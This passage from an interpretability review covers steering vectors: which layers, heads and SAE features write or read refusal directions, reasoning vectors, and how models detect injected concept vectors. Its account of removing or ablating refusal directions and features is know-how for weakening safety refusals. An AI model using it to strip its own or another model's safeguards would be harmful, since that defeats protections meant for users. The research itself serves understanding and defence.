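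Using 28% to 48% of these attention and MLP layers kept 88% to 101% of the effect. Removing the direction from only the other layers had little effect in Gemma and Phi-4 Mini, but it had 34.6% of the full effect in Qwen3-4B, so that model seems to have more than one way to produce the direction. Attention layers made the largest individual contributions, while MLP contributions were smaller and more spread out. Two MLP layers in Qwen3-4B pushed against the direction, like the opposing heads that Cheng and colleagues found.

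The smaller intervention can reduce MMLU performance much less. In Phi-4 Mini, removing the direction from every earlier layer lowered the score by 22.4 points, compared with 2.0 points for the selected set. In the other three models, the scores under the two interventions differed by less than a point.

Siu and colleagues also report that refusal depends on about half of the stream's coordinates. They interpret this as a sign that the direction lines up with the coordinate axes, but their evidence is weak. They kept the direction's largest coordinates, enough to hold 95% of its squared length, which took 51% to 54% of the coordinates. The largest 55% or so of a long list of normally distributed random numbers would hold the same share. As a control, they rotated the direction at random without rotating the activations, and the effect largely disappeared. But the rotated direction is random,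 and removing a random direction should do little to refusals however many coordinates one keeps.

Together, the two studies give a rough picture of Gemma 2 2B in which attention and MLP layers between layers 4 and 12 write most of the refusal direction, and heads and MLPs from layer 15 onwards respond to a vector added there. The studies used different prompts and slightly different vectors, so nobody has yet traced a single direction from the parts that write it to the parts that read it.

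### Reasoning vectors in the last two layers

The components that read a steering vector are easiest to identify near the end of a model, where few remain to read it. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) used this in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* to study vectors that improve mathematical reasoning. They trained one vector at a time with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 14.3% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks before training and 43.8% after ordinary training of the whole model. A single vector raised the average to 29.4% when added in the last layer and 36.9% when added in the layer before it.

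The vector in the last layer can affect only the output scores. It mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". Starting the answer with "To" and no steering gave about three quarters of the gain from the vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding word was "Step" and the vector's effect was much weaker. This is an unusually complete explanation of a steering vector, though the effect it describes is more modest than "better reasoning" would suggest.

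Only the last layer and the output layer can read a vector added at the second-to-last layer. Sinii and colleagues added the vector at different points in the last layer to see which ones mattered. In Qwen, bypassing the attention heads kept more than half of the gain, so much of the effect came through the MLP and the output layer. Adding the vector to the queries or keys of any single head made little difference, but adding it to the values of one particular head recovered the rest of the gain. As in the refusal models, the vector changed what a head copied rather than which tokens it attended to.

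That head may just be passing the vector on to the MLP. Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector that entered the stream after attention, and it reached 38.8%, about the same as the original. The result was less clear in Llama, where skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain and no single head accounted for the rest. But a vector trained after attention again did as well as the original.

The tests of queries and keys are weaker evidence than the freezing experiments because they changed one head at a time and could have missed effects that depend on several heads together. Sinii and colleagues also leave the middle layers, where people usually steer, for later work.

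Another of their results shows why the weights $\gamma$ belong in the formula for the steering value vector. In Qwen, vectors trained at layers 23 and 24 reached only about 21%, compared with 35.5% at layer 22 and 38.2% at layer 25. The rescaling at the start of layer 25 caused the drop, since a vector inserted just after that rescaling worked about as well as one at layer 25. A vector can therefore fail because the rescaling weakens it before it reaches readers that could use it.

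The circuit probably also depends on the choice of layer. As an early vector's effects moved through the model, they became almost perpendicular to the vectors trained at later layers. But by the final layer, the effects of vectors from every layer except the last were fairly similar, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75. Vectors from different layers may therefore have different readers and still push the output in much the same direction.

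### When attention patterns may matter more

A vector can steer refusal while barely depending on where heads attend, because whether to refuse is mostly a single decision about the whole request. A vector present at every position can influence that decision without moving information between positions. Some other behaviours consist of attending to the right part of the input. For audio models, *Steering Where to Listen* (2026) builds a vector from the difference between instructions to focus on the meaningful part of a recording and instructions to focus on all of it, and reports that steering redirects attention over time. *Pixels Versus Priors* (2025) found that steering vectors in image-processing models changed how much attention went to the image, and did so more than changing the prompt.

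A changed attention pattern doesn't prove that steering works through attention. In *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), for example, prompts that invite sycophancy shifted one head's attention more than any other's, but removing that head barely affected the output. Its new pattern was a result of the model's changed state rather than a cause of the behaviour. The audio and image findings would be more convincing with the freezing test that Cheng and colleagues used.

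Attention also depends on how researchers add the vector. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) compared two kinds of trained vector in Gemma 2 2B. Vectors added only to the prompt left attention patterns mostly intact, while the other kind greatly weakened attention among the instruction's tokens. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes steering methods that redirect attention by adding vectors directly to the queries.

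The finding about values and attention patterns is well supported for refusal vectors added at every position, at one well-chosen layer, in three models of up to 8 billion parameters. The results for reasoning vectors make it more plausible that the finding holds for other behaviours, but only near the end of the model. The exact circuits are less likely to be the same in other models, since the three refusal models differ in how much they rely on attention and MLPs. The formula for the steering value vector should apply to any vector added at every position in a model with this kind of rescaling, though which heads matter will depend on the behaviour.

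## Which later features respond to an added vector?

Cheng and colleagues found that at least half of the strongest connections in their refusal circuits lead to MLP layers, but they didn't look inside those layers. Other researchers have used SAEs and transcoders to see which features change when they add a vector. The most detailed trace comes from a model asked whether anyone has tampered with its activations. In that model, a few hundred late features promote the answer "no" until the vector's effects suppress them. Two other studies explain how models detect an added vector differently, one in terms of attention heads and one as a gradual rotation of the vector's effects. Most of the difference seems to come from where the researchers added the vector and which parts of the model they examined.

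### Measuring effects through the text

Chalnev and colleagues measured what a steering vector does without decomposing it. They worked at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with a Gemma Scope SAE, and repeated this procedure for each vector:

1. Have the model write 896 texts of 32 tokens each while adding the vector, and compare them with texts written without it.
2. Run both sets of texts through the model with no steering, and encode the activations at layer 12.
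3. Average each feature's activity over each set, and subtract the unsteered average from the steered one.

As with encode-then-subtract, the encoder receives only ordinary activations and the differences can be negative.

An added vector can have effects quite unlike its contents. One feature is active on the names of months, but steering with its direction made the model write the digits of years. The feature is active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year often comes next. Similarly, a feature for "say" increased the activity of a feature for "hello". In the month example, however, the largest effect was on a feature that has no clear meaning and is active on 45% of all tokens.

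To predict such effects for new vectors, Chalnev and colleagues fitted a linear map to 50,000 vectors and their measured effects:

$$\hat y = vM + b .$$

Here $\hat y$ lists the predicted change in every feature, and column $M_j$ of the matrix describes how the vector affects feature $j$. The constant $b$ captures changes that occur whatever the vector. To target feature $j$, they used the vector

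$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{Mb}{\lVert Mb\rVert},$$

where the second term counteracts the common changes. This is the map that Soo and colleagues later reused in FGAA.

As in the FGAA comparison, the targeted vectors scored higher on average than ordinary contrastive ones, so the map captures some of what steering does. But it is only a rough summary. If it were accurate, one could use its pseudoinverse to build a vector that changes only the target feature. Vectors built this way scored only 0.120 on average, compared with 0.360 for the targeted ones.

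This method shows the result of steering but not the steps inside the model that produce it. When Chalnev and colleagues steered with a wedding feature, for example, a feature for visiting family became more active. This could happen without any later part of the model responding to a "family" component in the vector, because once the model has written about a wedding, it is likely to mention relatives in the next few words. The method also misses any feature that changed inside the steered model without affecting the text, because the second run doesn't include the steering vector. Chalnev and colleagues say they weren't studying how features in one layer affect those in another.

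A more direct approach is to compare later features on the same text with and without the vector. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) does this to count how many later features change when a single feature's direction is added to the residual stream. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that steering at layer 16 smoothly shifts the overall distribution of SAE activations as far as layer 31. But many features may change without affecting the output, and finding the ones that affect it requires intervening on them.

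### Asking a model whether someone has steered it

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to Claude models and asked the models whether they detected an "injected thought". The best models detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how this detection works in Gemma 3 27B, which has openly available transcoders.

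They made vectors for 500 concepts. Each vector was the activation at the end of a prompt such as "Tell me about bread", minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They added each vector at layer 37 of 62, at four times its original length. They told the model that a researcher would inject a thought on half the trials, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. GPT-4.1-mini judged the replies.

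This behaviour is convenient to trace because a vector for bread has no obvious connection to the word "yes". Such a vector could plausibly make the model say "bread", but answering "yes" to a question about injection requires some intermediate step.

On average, the model detected the vector in 38.2% of trials, and it never claimed to detect one when there was none. Of the 500 concepts, it detected 55 in at least 90% of trials, including garlic (100%), and 63 in none, including silk. The false-positive rate of zero depends on the trial number in the prompt. Macar and colleagues used numbers from 1 to 10, and found that "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples.

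A simpler explanation is that steering makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found this in Llama 3.1 8B. Steering raised the score of "Yes" at least as much on questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater as on the question about injected thoughts. The paper notes that larger models may not have this problem.

Macar and colleagues tested one version of this explanation, in which some concept vectors happen to lie along a direction that favours "yes". They took pairs of well-detected concepts and steered with the difference between their vectors, then with its reverse. If detection depended on a single direction, at most one of these two steering vectors could trigger it, but both did for 23.3% of pairs. They also swapped parts of the vectors between well-detected and poorly detected concepts. Swapping only the part along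 the direction that best separated the groups' averages cut detection of the well-detected concepts from 66.1% to 39.0%. Swapping the rest of the vector instead cut it almost as much, to 44.4%.

These tests are good evidence against a single "yes" direction. They don't rule out that a strong disturbance in many directions weakens the answer "no" to any question. Asking Gemma 3 27B the same control questions would test this more directly.

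### Features that favour "no"

To find the layers involved in detection, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time with its unsteered average. Replacing the output of the layer 45 MLP reduced detection the most, from 39.0% to 24.2%, while replacing that of any single attention layer had little effect. The layer 45 MLP was also the only component that clearly raised detection when they copied its steered output into an unsteered run.

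They then used transcoders with about 262,000 features per layer to look inside the MLPs. They scored each feature by how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No":

$$\text{score}_i = a_i\; d_i \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}),$$

where $a_i$ is the feature's activation, $d_i$ is its output direction, and the two $u$ vectors are the directions the model uses to score the two words. They call the 200 features with the most negative scores *gates*.

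The top-ranked gate is feature 9959 at layer 45. In ordinary text, it is active just before an emphatic "no", as in "can't say no" or "oh no". In the experiment, it was most active without steering, and either adding or subtracting a concept vector made it less active. A graph of its activation against steering strength therefore looks like an upside-down V.

To test whether the gates matter, Macar and colleagues restored them to their unsteered values while steering the model. Detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the gates their steered values in a run with no vector, the model reported detecting one in up to 25.1% of trials. Intervening on the 200 features that most promoted "Yes" had no such effect. So the late features that matter most here are turned down by steering, and a list of the features that steering activates would omit them.

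### Features that suppress the gates

A single transcoder feature can't easily produce an upside-down V by itself. Its score before the threshold is roughly a linear function of its input, so as the steering strength $s$ increases, the score can rise or fall but can't do one and then the other. Two earlier features can solve this together. Suppose one has activation $\max(0, s)$ and the other $\max(0, -s)$, and the gate's activation is

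$$10 - 2\max(0, s) - 2\max(0, -s) .$$

This is 10 without steering and 4 at both $s = 3$ and $s = -3$.

Macar and colleagues looked for earlier features of this kind, which they call *evidence carriers*. A feature qualified if its activation rose with steering strength and correlated with both detecting and naming the concept, and if its output pushed the gates' activation down. Hundreds of thousands of features qualified. They were most common at layer 38, immediately after the injection, while the gates were in layers 45 to 61.

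Some evidence carriers are specific to a concept, such as one for geological terms that responded to the vector for granite. Others respond to many vectors, such as a feature for interjections and informal phrases that was among the strongest carriers for bread, trees, monuments and constellations. These general features are one way that unrelated vectors can suppress the same gates.

For six example concepts, restoring all the evidence carriers to their unsteered values roughly doubled the activation of feature 9959, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950. Restoring features only weakly connected to the gate had almost no effect. Rescaling could also produce an upside-down V, because a large vector in either direction dilutes whatever normally activates the gate. Rescaling may contribute, but this comparison shows that the carriers also suppress the gate.

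The next table compares the effects of the two groups on the model's answers.

| Measurement | Gates (up to 200) | Evidence carriers (441,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection with steering | 39.5% | 38.6% |
| After restoring the features to unsteered values | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Detection without steering, after giving the features steered values | up to 25.1% | about 10.5% |

The 441,000 carriers make up about 7% of all the transcoder features in the layers studied. They matter together, but no small group of them was necessary or sufficient. Unlike the gates, which are few enough to inspect, the carriers are closer to a statistical description of how the MLPs respond.

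### Predicting which vectors the model detects

Macar and colleagues also used later features to predict how often the model would detect each concept. They fitted a ridge regression, a linear model that penalises large weights. The penalty was needed because there were 4,500 features and only 500 concepts. On concepts left out of the fit, the predictions explained 62.4% of the variance in detection rates ($R^2 = 0.624$). Ridge regression on the concept vectors themselves gave an $R^2$ of 0.444, and position along the single best-separating direction gave 0.309.

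The prompt is essentially the same every time, so the later features depend only on the vector and can't contain information that it lacks. Their improvement over the raw vectors must therefore come from putting that information in a form that is easier to use in a linear model. This supports the idea that the layers after the injection do some non-linear processing that matters for detection. It doesn't show that the 4,500 features cause detection, and more than a third of the variance remains unexplained.

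The length of the vector is not what separates the concepts, since it had only a weak negative correlation with detection (−0.151).

### Features that respond and features that matter

A feature can respond strongly to steering and have no influence on the answer, or influence the answer and barely respond to steering. Macar and colleagues combined the two in a measure called *steering attribution*. For a feature with activation $A_i$, steering strength $s$ and output score $L$, it is

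$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial A_i}\cdot\frac{\partial A_i}{\partial s} .$$

They multiplied each feature's influence on the output by its response to steering, then summed the results over strengths from zero to full, much as Cheng and colleagues averaged their gradients over ten strengths. For the bread vector, food features and features unrelated to any concept both fed into the evidence carriers, and feature 9959 was the dominant gate. This agrees with the ablations, although both analyses use the same transcoders.

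A vector trained to improve detection shows why both factors matter. It was always present at layer 29 and raised detection of other vectors by 74.7 percentage points on new concepts, still with no false positives. The SAE features most associated with the trained vector were for function words and punctuation, which do not explain its effect. Projecting the vector onto the vocabulary revealed a "YES" direction that became prominent a few layers later. With the trained vector present, feature 9959 was suppressed and the attribution shifted to features in the last few layers.

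The improvement didn't extend to other kinds of self-knowledge. The model recognised less often that someone else had written part of its reply (16.1% of cases, down from 36.3%). Macar and colleagues think the trained vector mostly makes the model more assertive.

### Naming the concept

The model uses largely different parts to detect a vector and to name its concept. To test naming separately, Macar and colleagues began the model's reply with a sentence saying it had detected a thought, then let the model fill in the concept. It named the correct concept 57.7% of the time. Restoring the gates reduced this only to 46.2%, although it had prevented most detections. Restoring the evidence carriers reduced it to 38.3%, which makes sense because many of them are specific to a concept.

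Detection worked best when the vector was added in the middle layers, while naming improved towards the end of the model, where the vector needs less processing to affect the next word. The model sometimes named the concept without detecting the vector. With a vector for irony, for example, it denied detecting anything, then compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can detect that something is wrong without reliably identifying the concept, and that they often guess a common word instead.

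### What training adds

The detection circuit seems to develop after a model's initial training on text. The base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect a vector about 40% of the time, whether or not one had been added. In that version, the upside-down V was much weaker and no single layer stood out. Macar and colleagues used the transcoders trained on the chat model for both versions, and these may fit the base model less well. This doesn't affect the layer-by-layer results, which don't use transcoders.

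Published snapshots of another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, indicate that it learned to tell steered trials from unsteered ones during direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. Training on example answers alone wasn't enough. Randomly swapping the better and worse answers in the pairs removed nearly all of the benefit.

Removing the refusal direction from Gemma raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% at half the usual steering strength, while false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Feature 9959's response kept its upside-down V shape. Refusal training therefore seems to discourage the model from reporting a vector, but the gates don't depend on it.

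### A circuit made of attention heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues criticised this account. They object that a transcoder is a separately trained approximation, so its features may not match the model's own computation. They also object to relying on a language model to judge free-form replies, and to choosing components by a cut-off on attribution scores.

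Zou and colleagues' own task can be scored without a judge. They list ten labelled words in the prompt and add a concept vector at one of them or at none. The model must answer with the label or "none", and only its first token is scored. Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B found the right position in 54%, 44% and 66% of trials, compared with 10% for guessing. These rates don't describe typical concepts, because they come from the 300 concepts that had worked best in each model.

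Zou and colleagues then trained a switch for each attention head in a range of middle layers, allowing exactly 32 to be on. They trained one set of switches to find the heads that best produced a report when their outputs came from a steered run, and another to find the heads that best prevented a report when their outputs came from an unsteered run. They call the heads in both sets *gate heads*. The table shows the effects of these heads on new concepts.

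| Measurement | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a position, no vector | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Same, with gate heads from a steered run | 41.8% | 69.3% | 62.6% |
| Answers "none", vector added | 37.7% | 25.3% | 23.8% |
| Same, with gate heads from an unsteered run | 81.5% | 60.7% | 80.7% |

One or two *router heads* in a later layer help determine which position the model reports. When the gate heads' outputs came from an injection at one position and the router heads' outputs came from an injection at another, the model reported the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate heads' position in 3% to 5%. But when the gate heads were unsteered, steered outputs from the router heads didn't restore most reports.

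Attention patterns matter here, unlike in refusal steering. When Zou and colleagues forced the router heads to attend to a different candidate, that candidate's position became the most common answer in all three models, though only narrowly in Gemma. This fits the earlier prediction that attention patterns should matter when the vector is at only a few positions.

Zou and colleagues also compared concepts that the models located well with concepts they located badly. Vectors for the well-located concepts changed the gate heads' keys and values only slightly more, by a factor of 1.04 to 1.22. The larger difference was in how well those changes lined up with what the heads were reading, by a factor of 1.13 to 3.85, so the heads can pick up little of a vector even when it is large.

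Their criticisms apply to some of the earlier results more than others. The meanings and exact number of the gate features depend on the transcoders, but the importance of the layer 45 MLP doesn't, because Macar and colleagues replaced its actual output. A faulty judge also seems unlikely to explain the fall in detection from 39.5% to 10.1%, since most of these replies plainly affirm or deny an injection. The number 200 is arbitrary, but the interventions tested the chosen features separately from the scores used to find them.

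The head-based method searched only attention heads, so it could not have found gates in the MLPs. As with task vector cleaning, training the switches to change the answer also favours the heads that change it most, although random sets of heads from the same layers did worse. The injections were early, at layer 3 in Qwen and layer 0 in the other two models, so nearly the whole model processes the vector before the router heads do. Zou and colleagues leave the MLPs' part in this processing to future work.

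### A model trained to detect steering

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report added vectors. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of vectors for new concepts, up from 7.9% before fine-tuning. It named the concept for 71.2% of the vectors and had no false positives.

They studied the mechanism in Gemma 2 9B, adding vectors at layer 28 of 42. Removing the five most important attention heads in any one layer changed detection by less than 3%. They concluded that detection doesn't depend on a small circuit, so they tracked the vector's total effect on the residual stream. For each later layer, they subtracted the unsteered activation from the steered one and compared the result with a shared *detection direction*, the average of these differences at the last layer. The vectors for 18 new concepts began in different directions but gradually rotated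 towards the detection direction, and their cosine similarity with it rose steadily from about 0.2 at layer 28 to about 0.75 at layer 41.

Some convergence is unsurprising. The model had learned to begin its reply in much the same way for every concept, so its activations just before the output should have something in common. A further test is more informative. Rivera and Africa fitted a map that predicts the effect at the last layer from the original vector $v$:

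$$\hat\Delta = Av + b .$$

On new concepts, the prediction had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the true effect, compared with 0.44 for a rescaled $v$. Adding $\hat\Delta$ directly at layer 41, which skips the layers in between, gave a 0.503 probability of reporting detection, almost the same as the 0.502 from ordinary steering. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave only 0.326, less than the probability without any steering. So the middle layers must transform the vector before it can trigger a report, and a linear map approximates the result well. The map doesn't show which heads or MLP features carry out this transformation, and 140 training examples are too few to determine the matrix $A$.

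Detecting the vector didn't help the models resist it. In five models, steering toward wrong answers to factual questions succeeded 4 to 25 percentage points more often after the detection training. Damage from fine-tuning may be part of the reason, but the result also suggests that the parts of a model used to report a vector do little to stop other parts from responding to it.

### Do the three accounts conflict?

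The studies disagree about attention mostly because their methods differ. Rivera and Africa removed five heads in one layer, which left the heads in every other layer able to compensate. Zou and colleagues changed 32 heads across several layers at once. When Rivera and Africa froze all the attention outputs from layers 29 to 41, detection fell close to the unsteered level or below it, so attention mattered in their model too. Macar and colleagues replaced attention layers one at a time and acknowledge that the layers may contribute together.

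The tasks also differ in that the ten-word task requires attention heads to carry information from the altered word to the end of the prompt. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) makes the same point about models fine-tuned to introspect, and describes heads that resemble the gate features because they attend selectively to the altered token under positive or negative injection. Heads could therefore move the evidence and MLP features could turn it into an answer within one circuit, but nobody has tested both in one model with the same vectors.

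Gradual rotation is also compatible with gates. If many vectors suppress the same features for "no", they all remove the same directions from the residual stream, and their effects become more alike as more gates turn off. For the concept of anger, Rivera and Africa's fitted map predicts a strong push away from "No" and a weaker one towards "Yes". Suppressed gates would produce this pattern, but fine-tuning may have created another mechanism that leads to the same answer.

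The accounts differ on whether models detect any unusual activation or only certain kinds. Macar and colleagues describe their circuit as an anomaly detector. Zou and colleagues found that random vectors of the same length produced no more reports than no vector at all, and concluded that the models respond specifically to concepts. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because they selected the concepts for high accuracy but didn't select the random vectors. Rivera and Africa's model also rejected 94% of random vectors, but they had trained it to do so. Even so, Gemma 3 27B never detected 63 of the 500 concept vectors, and their length doesn't explain why, so "anomaly detector" is probably too broad a name for its circuit.

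## Do the features found in a refusal vector cause refusal?

Some of the features found in a refusal vector cause refusal, but a feature's presence in the vector is weak evidence that it does. Several groups have changed individual features and checked whether the model refuses. In the most detailed of these experiments, only one of the features tested produced refusal wording, and it controlled the first word of the reply more than it controlled whether the model refused.

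A feature's direction may resemble the refusal vector, the feature may be active when the model refuses, or changing the feature may change whether the model refuses. These three claims are easy to confuse, but only the last is about causes. The feature is sufficient to cause refusals if adding it produces them, and necessary if removing it prevents them.

A feature can be active without having the effect its label suggests, because its encoder direction determines when it is active but not what it adds to the stream. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) looked for features whose decoder direction favours a tight group of related words, such as "trust" and "distrust". In at least 88% of pairs, removing such a feature changed the score of its top word more than removing a comparison feature of the same size did. But only about a quarter of the features in Gemma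 2 2B and 9B were like this. For the rest, the favoured words reveal little about what the feature does.

### A refusal that begins with "As"

In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei studied refusals unrelated to safety in Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei asked the model 784 factual questions. It answered 402 incorrectly and declined to answer 147, all about events after its training data ends. The refusals nearly always began with a phrase such as "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Kazei then trained a linear classifier to tell the refusals from the wrong answers using the model's activations just before it replied, and used the classifier's direction as the refusal direction.

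Feature 2191, which favours the word "as", was the only one of the 32,768 features in a published SAE to reach the top eight in all three rankings (direct encoding, similarity and difference in activity). The other prominent features represented hedging, official-sounding language, polite phrasing, the word "please", the first person and apologies. These features therefore reflect a formal, deferential way of speaking more than a judgement about what the model knows.

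To test feature 2191, Kazei took 30 questions that the model had answered wrongly and added the feature's direction once, just before the reply. None of the replies would have begun with a refusal at a strength of 200, but all 30 would have at 750. The apology feature was active on 97% of refusals, but adding it never made the model begin with "Sorry" or "Oops", even at strengths that were more than enough for feature 2191. Adding the feature for official-sounding language did not produce the words associated with it either. These two features might still affect the tone later in a reply, which a test of the opening would miss.

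Even feature 2191 mostly determines how the reply begins. Only about a third of the altered replies became real refusals. The others began with something like "As of 2024" and went on to give an answer. When Kazei left the activations alone and started the reply with the refusal's opening words, about a third of the replies were again refusals. So the feature seems to cause the opening, and the rest of the reply depends on how the model continues from those words. Similarly, on questions the model had originally answered correctly, a strong push along the refusal direction made every reply begin like a refusal, but 53% still gave the right answer.

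The strength of the push also matters. Feature 2191's activation averages 268 on refusals. A push of 200 changed none of the 30 openings. If the feature's decoder direction has length one, as is common, the push that changed all 30 was nearly three times as strong as the feature's normal contribution. The feature therefore probably works together with something else in ordinary refusals.

This case also shows that a feature's similarity to a steering vector is a poor guide to its effect. Feature 2191 has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with the refusal direction that Kazei used for steering, so it accounts for about 6% of that direction's squared length. Yet steering with the feature had the same effect on the opening at about half the strength. Kazei concludes that the refusal direction works through this feature. As with task vectors, removing the feature from the direction and steering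 with the remainder would test this more directly.

### What different kinds of refusal share

A model may also refuse a request because it is harmful, because it is incomplete or because it treats the model as a person. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between these directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. Strong steering along any of these directions still made the model refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests.

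The reason the model gave for refusing changed with the direction. The direction for requests that treat the model as a person made it talk about being an AI, while the direction for incomplete requests made it say that it didn't understand. This pattern was clearer in Gemma than in Llama 3 8B. With the first kind of direction, every refusal that Joad and colleagues checked in Gemma cited a lack of ability, while the most common reason in Llama was safety.

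Adding any one of the 11 directions is enough to cause refusal in Gemma, but removing any one stopped at most 14.1% of refusals in a mixed set of requests. Most refusals in Gemma therefore don't depend on any single one of these directions. This fits the earlier finding that quite different refusal vectors can act through nearly the same circuit. In Qwen, a few directions had much larger effects when removed.

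To find the features involved in refusal, Joad and colleagues scored each one by how much more often it was active on requests the model refused than on harmless requests it answered. A feature active on 80% of the refused requests and 10% of the answered ones would score 0.7. For each kind of refusal, they averaged the directions of the ten highest-scoring features and steered with the result.

In Gemma, this made the model refuse 71% to 100% of the test requests it should refuse, up from half. It also made the model refuse 65% to 100% of the harmless ones. Random sets of features had much weaker effects, so the chosen sets do influence refusal. But the experiment doesn't test each feature separately, so a set of ten could contain one feature like 2191 and nine like the apology feature.

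Joad and colleagues also report a core of features that all 11 kinds of refusal share. They listed the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each kind and found that, depending on the layer, between 878 and 893 were on all 11 lists. This is much weaker evidence than the steering results, for three reasons:

- They chose ten features for steering because larger sets began to include noisy ones, even though they tried no more than 15. Most of a list of 1,000 is therefore likely to be noise or features with little connection to refusal.
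- Most of the 11 kinds used the same pool of harmless requests for comparison, which makes the lists more alike.
- The lists overlap heavily even when the directions don't. The directions for incomplete requests and for mistaken refusals of harmless requests are almost perpendicular, yet their lists at layer 20 share 849 of 1,000 features.

The ten-feature lists are more informative, but their labels depend on which examples were used. GPT-4 labeled each feature based on the requests that activated it most. When the requests came from all the datasets, its label for feature 7137 was about missing input or external content. When they concerned crime, the label was about malware and revealing private information, and when they asked for things the model can't do, it was about transcribing attached media. The feature may represent something common to all three, or it may have several unrelated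 uses.

### Features that feed the refusal direction

These studies looked for features in the refusal direction or active at the point where the model is about to refuse. A different approach is to look earlier in the model for features that would make the refusal direction stronger. In 2025, researchers tried this in Gemma 2 2B. They took a refusal direction at layer 15 and measured how far the activation before the reply lay along it, which gives a number $R$. They then calculated the gradient of $R$ with respect to the activations at layer 5, and scored each layer 5 feature by

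$$RG_i = d_i \cdot \nabla_x R ,$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction and $x$ is the activation at one token. They added up the scores over all the tokens in the prompt.

Suppose the stream has two dimensions and the gradient at some token is $(2,\ -1)$. A feature with direction $(1,\ 0)$ scores 2, so adding three units of it should raise $R$ by about 6. A feature with direction $(0,\ 1)$ scores −1, so adding it should lower $R$. These are estimates for small changes, because the layers in between are non-linear.

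One of their test prompts was "Develop a strategy for hugging a person", which the model normally answers. The highest-scoring features included ones for sexual content, sexual violence and domination. The lowest-scoring ones included features for social gestures, greetings and farewells, so the ranking separated threatening readings of "hugging" from friendly ones. When the researchers added each of three high-scoring features only while the model read the prompt, it refused. The reasons it gave matched the added feature, which didn't happen when they added the refusal direction itself. Randomly chosen features moved $R$ much less.

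The score estimates what would happen if someone added a feature, whether or not the feature is already active, so a feature for sexual violence can score highly on a prompt that doesn't activate it. The method therefore found features that could make the model refuse this prompt, although the model had answered it. Estimating what a feature already contributes requires multiplying the score by the feature's activation, as attribution patching does.

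The researchers chose prompts close to the border between answering and refusing, and described them as heavily cherry-picked. They expected less interpretable features for prompts that the model clearly answers or refuses. The method is good for generating candidates, but three prompts are weak evidence of how often it works.

### From harm to refusal

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether features for harmful content activate separate features for refusing. They studied Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and first compared ways of choosing features by suppressing the chosen ones and checking whether refusals fell. Choosing the features most similar to the refusal direction worked in Llama but not in Gemma. Attribution patching alone also did poorly, because it scores only the first word of the reply. Shortlisting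 features by similarity and then ranking them by attribution worked best in both models.

Yeo and colleagues repeated this for seven kinds of harmful request. Seven features in Gemma and ten in Llama appeared on all seven lists, and suppressing these had the largest effect on refusal. The researchers call these refusal features and treat the other features on the lists as harm features, which represent particular subjects such as violence or drugs. To see whether the harm features influence the refusal features, they suppressed the harm features and measured what changed at the end of the prompt.

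| Effect of suppressing features | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in refusal features, after suppressing harm features | 48% | 51% |
| Fall in refusal features, after suppressing random features | 5% | 19% |
| Drop in the probability of "I", after suppressing harm features | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Drop in the probability of "I", after suppressing random features | 0.06 | 0.04 |

The model's refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I cannot help". The results are good evidence that features for harmful content help activate the features that produce refusal. This is more specific than showing that each set of features affects refusal, because it tests whether one set affects the other inside the model.

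The random sets were 100 times larger than the set of harm features, but most randomly chosen features will be inactive on any given prompt. The intervention only rescales existing activations, so it leaves those inactive features at zero. A better control would use features that are equally active but unrelated to harm. The intervention also suppressed the harm features more strongly than switching them off would, so the table may overstate how much the model normally depends on them.

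The names of the two groups may also mislead, because Yeo and colleagues assigned features by whether they appeared on all seven lists, not by what they represent. Every feature had passed the same test for similarity to the refusal direction. A feature for danger in general could count as a refusal feature because it is useful for all seven kinds of request.

Comparing requests without changing any features gives some independent support. Yeo and colleagues compared harmful requests whose wording disguises the harm with plain versions that the model refused. When the model answered the disguised request, the refusal features were 73% less active than on the plain version in Gemma and 40% less in Llama. When it still refused, they were only 18% and 10% less active. This links the features' activity at natural strengths to the model's decisions, though it doesn't show that the features caused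 those decisions.

### Does a feature have the same effect every time?

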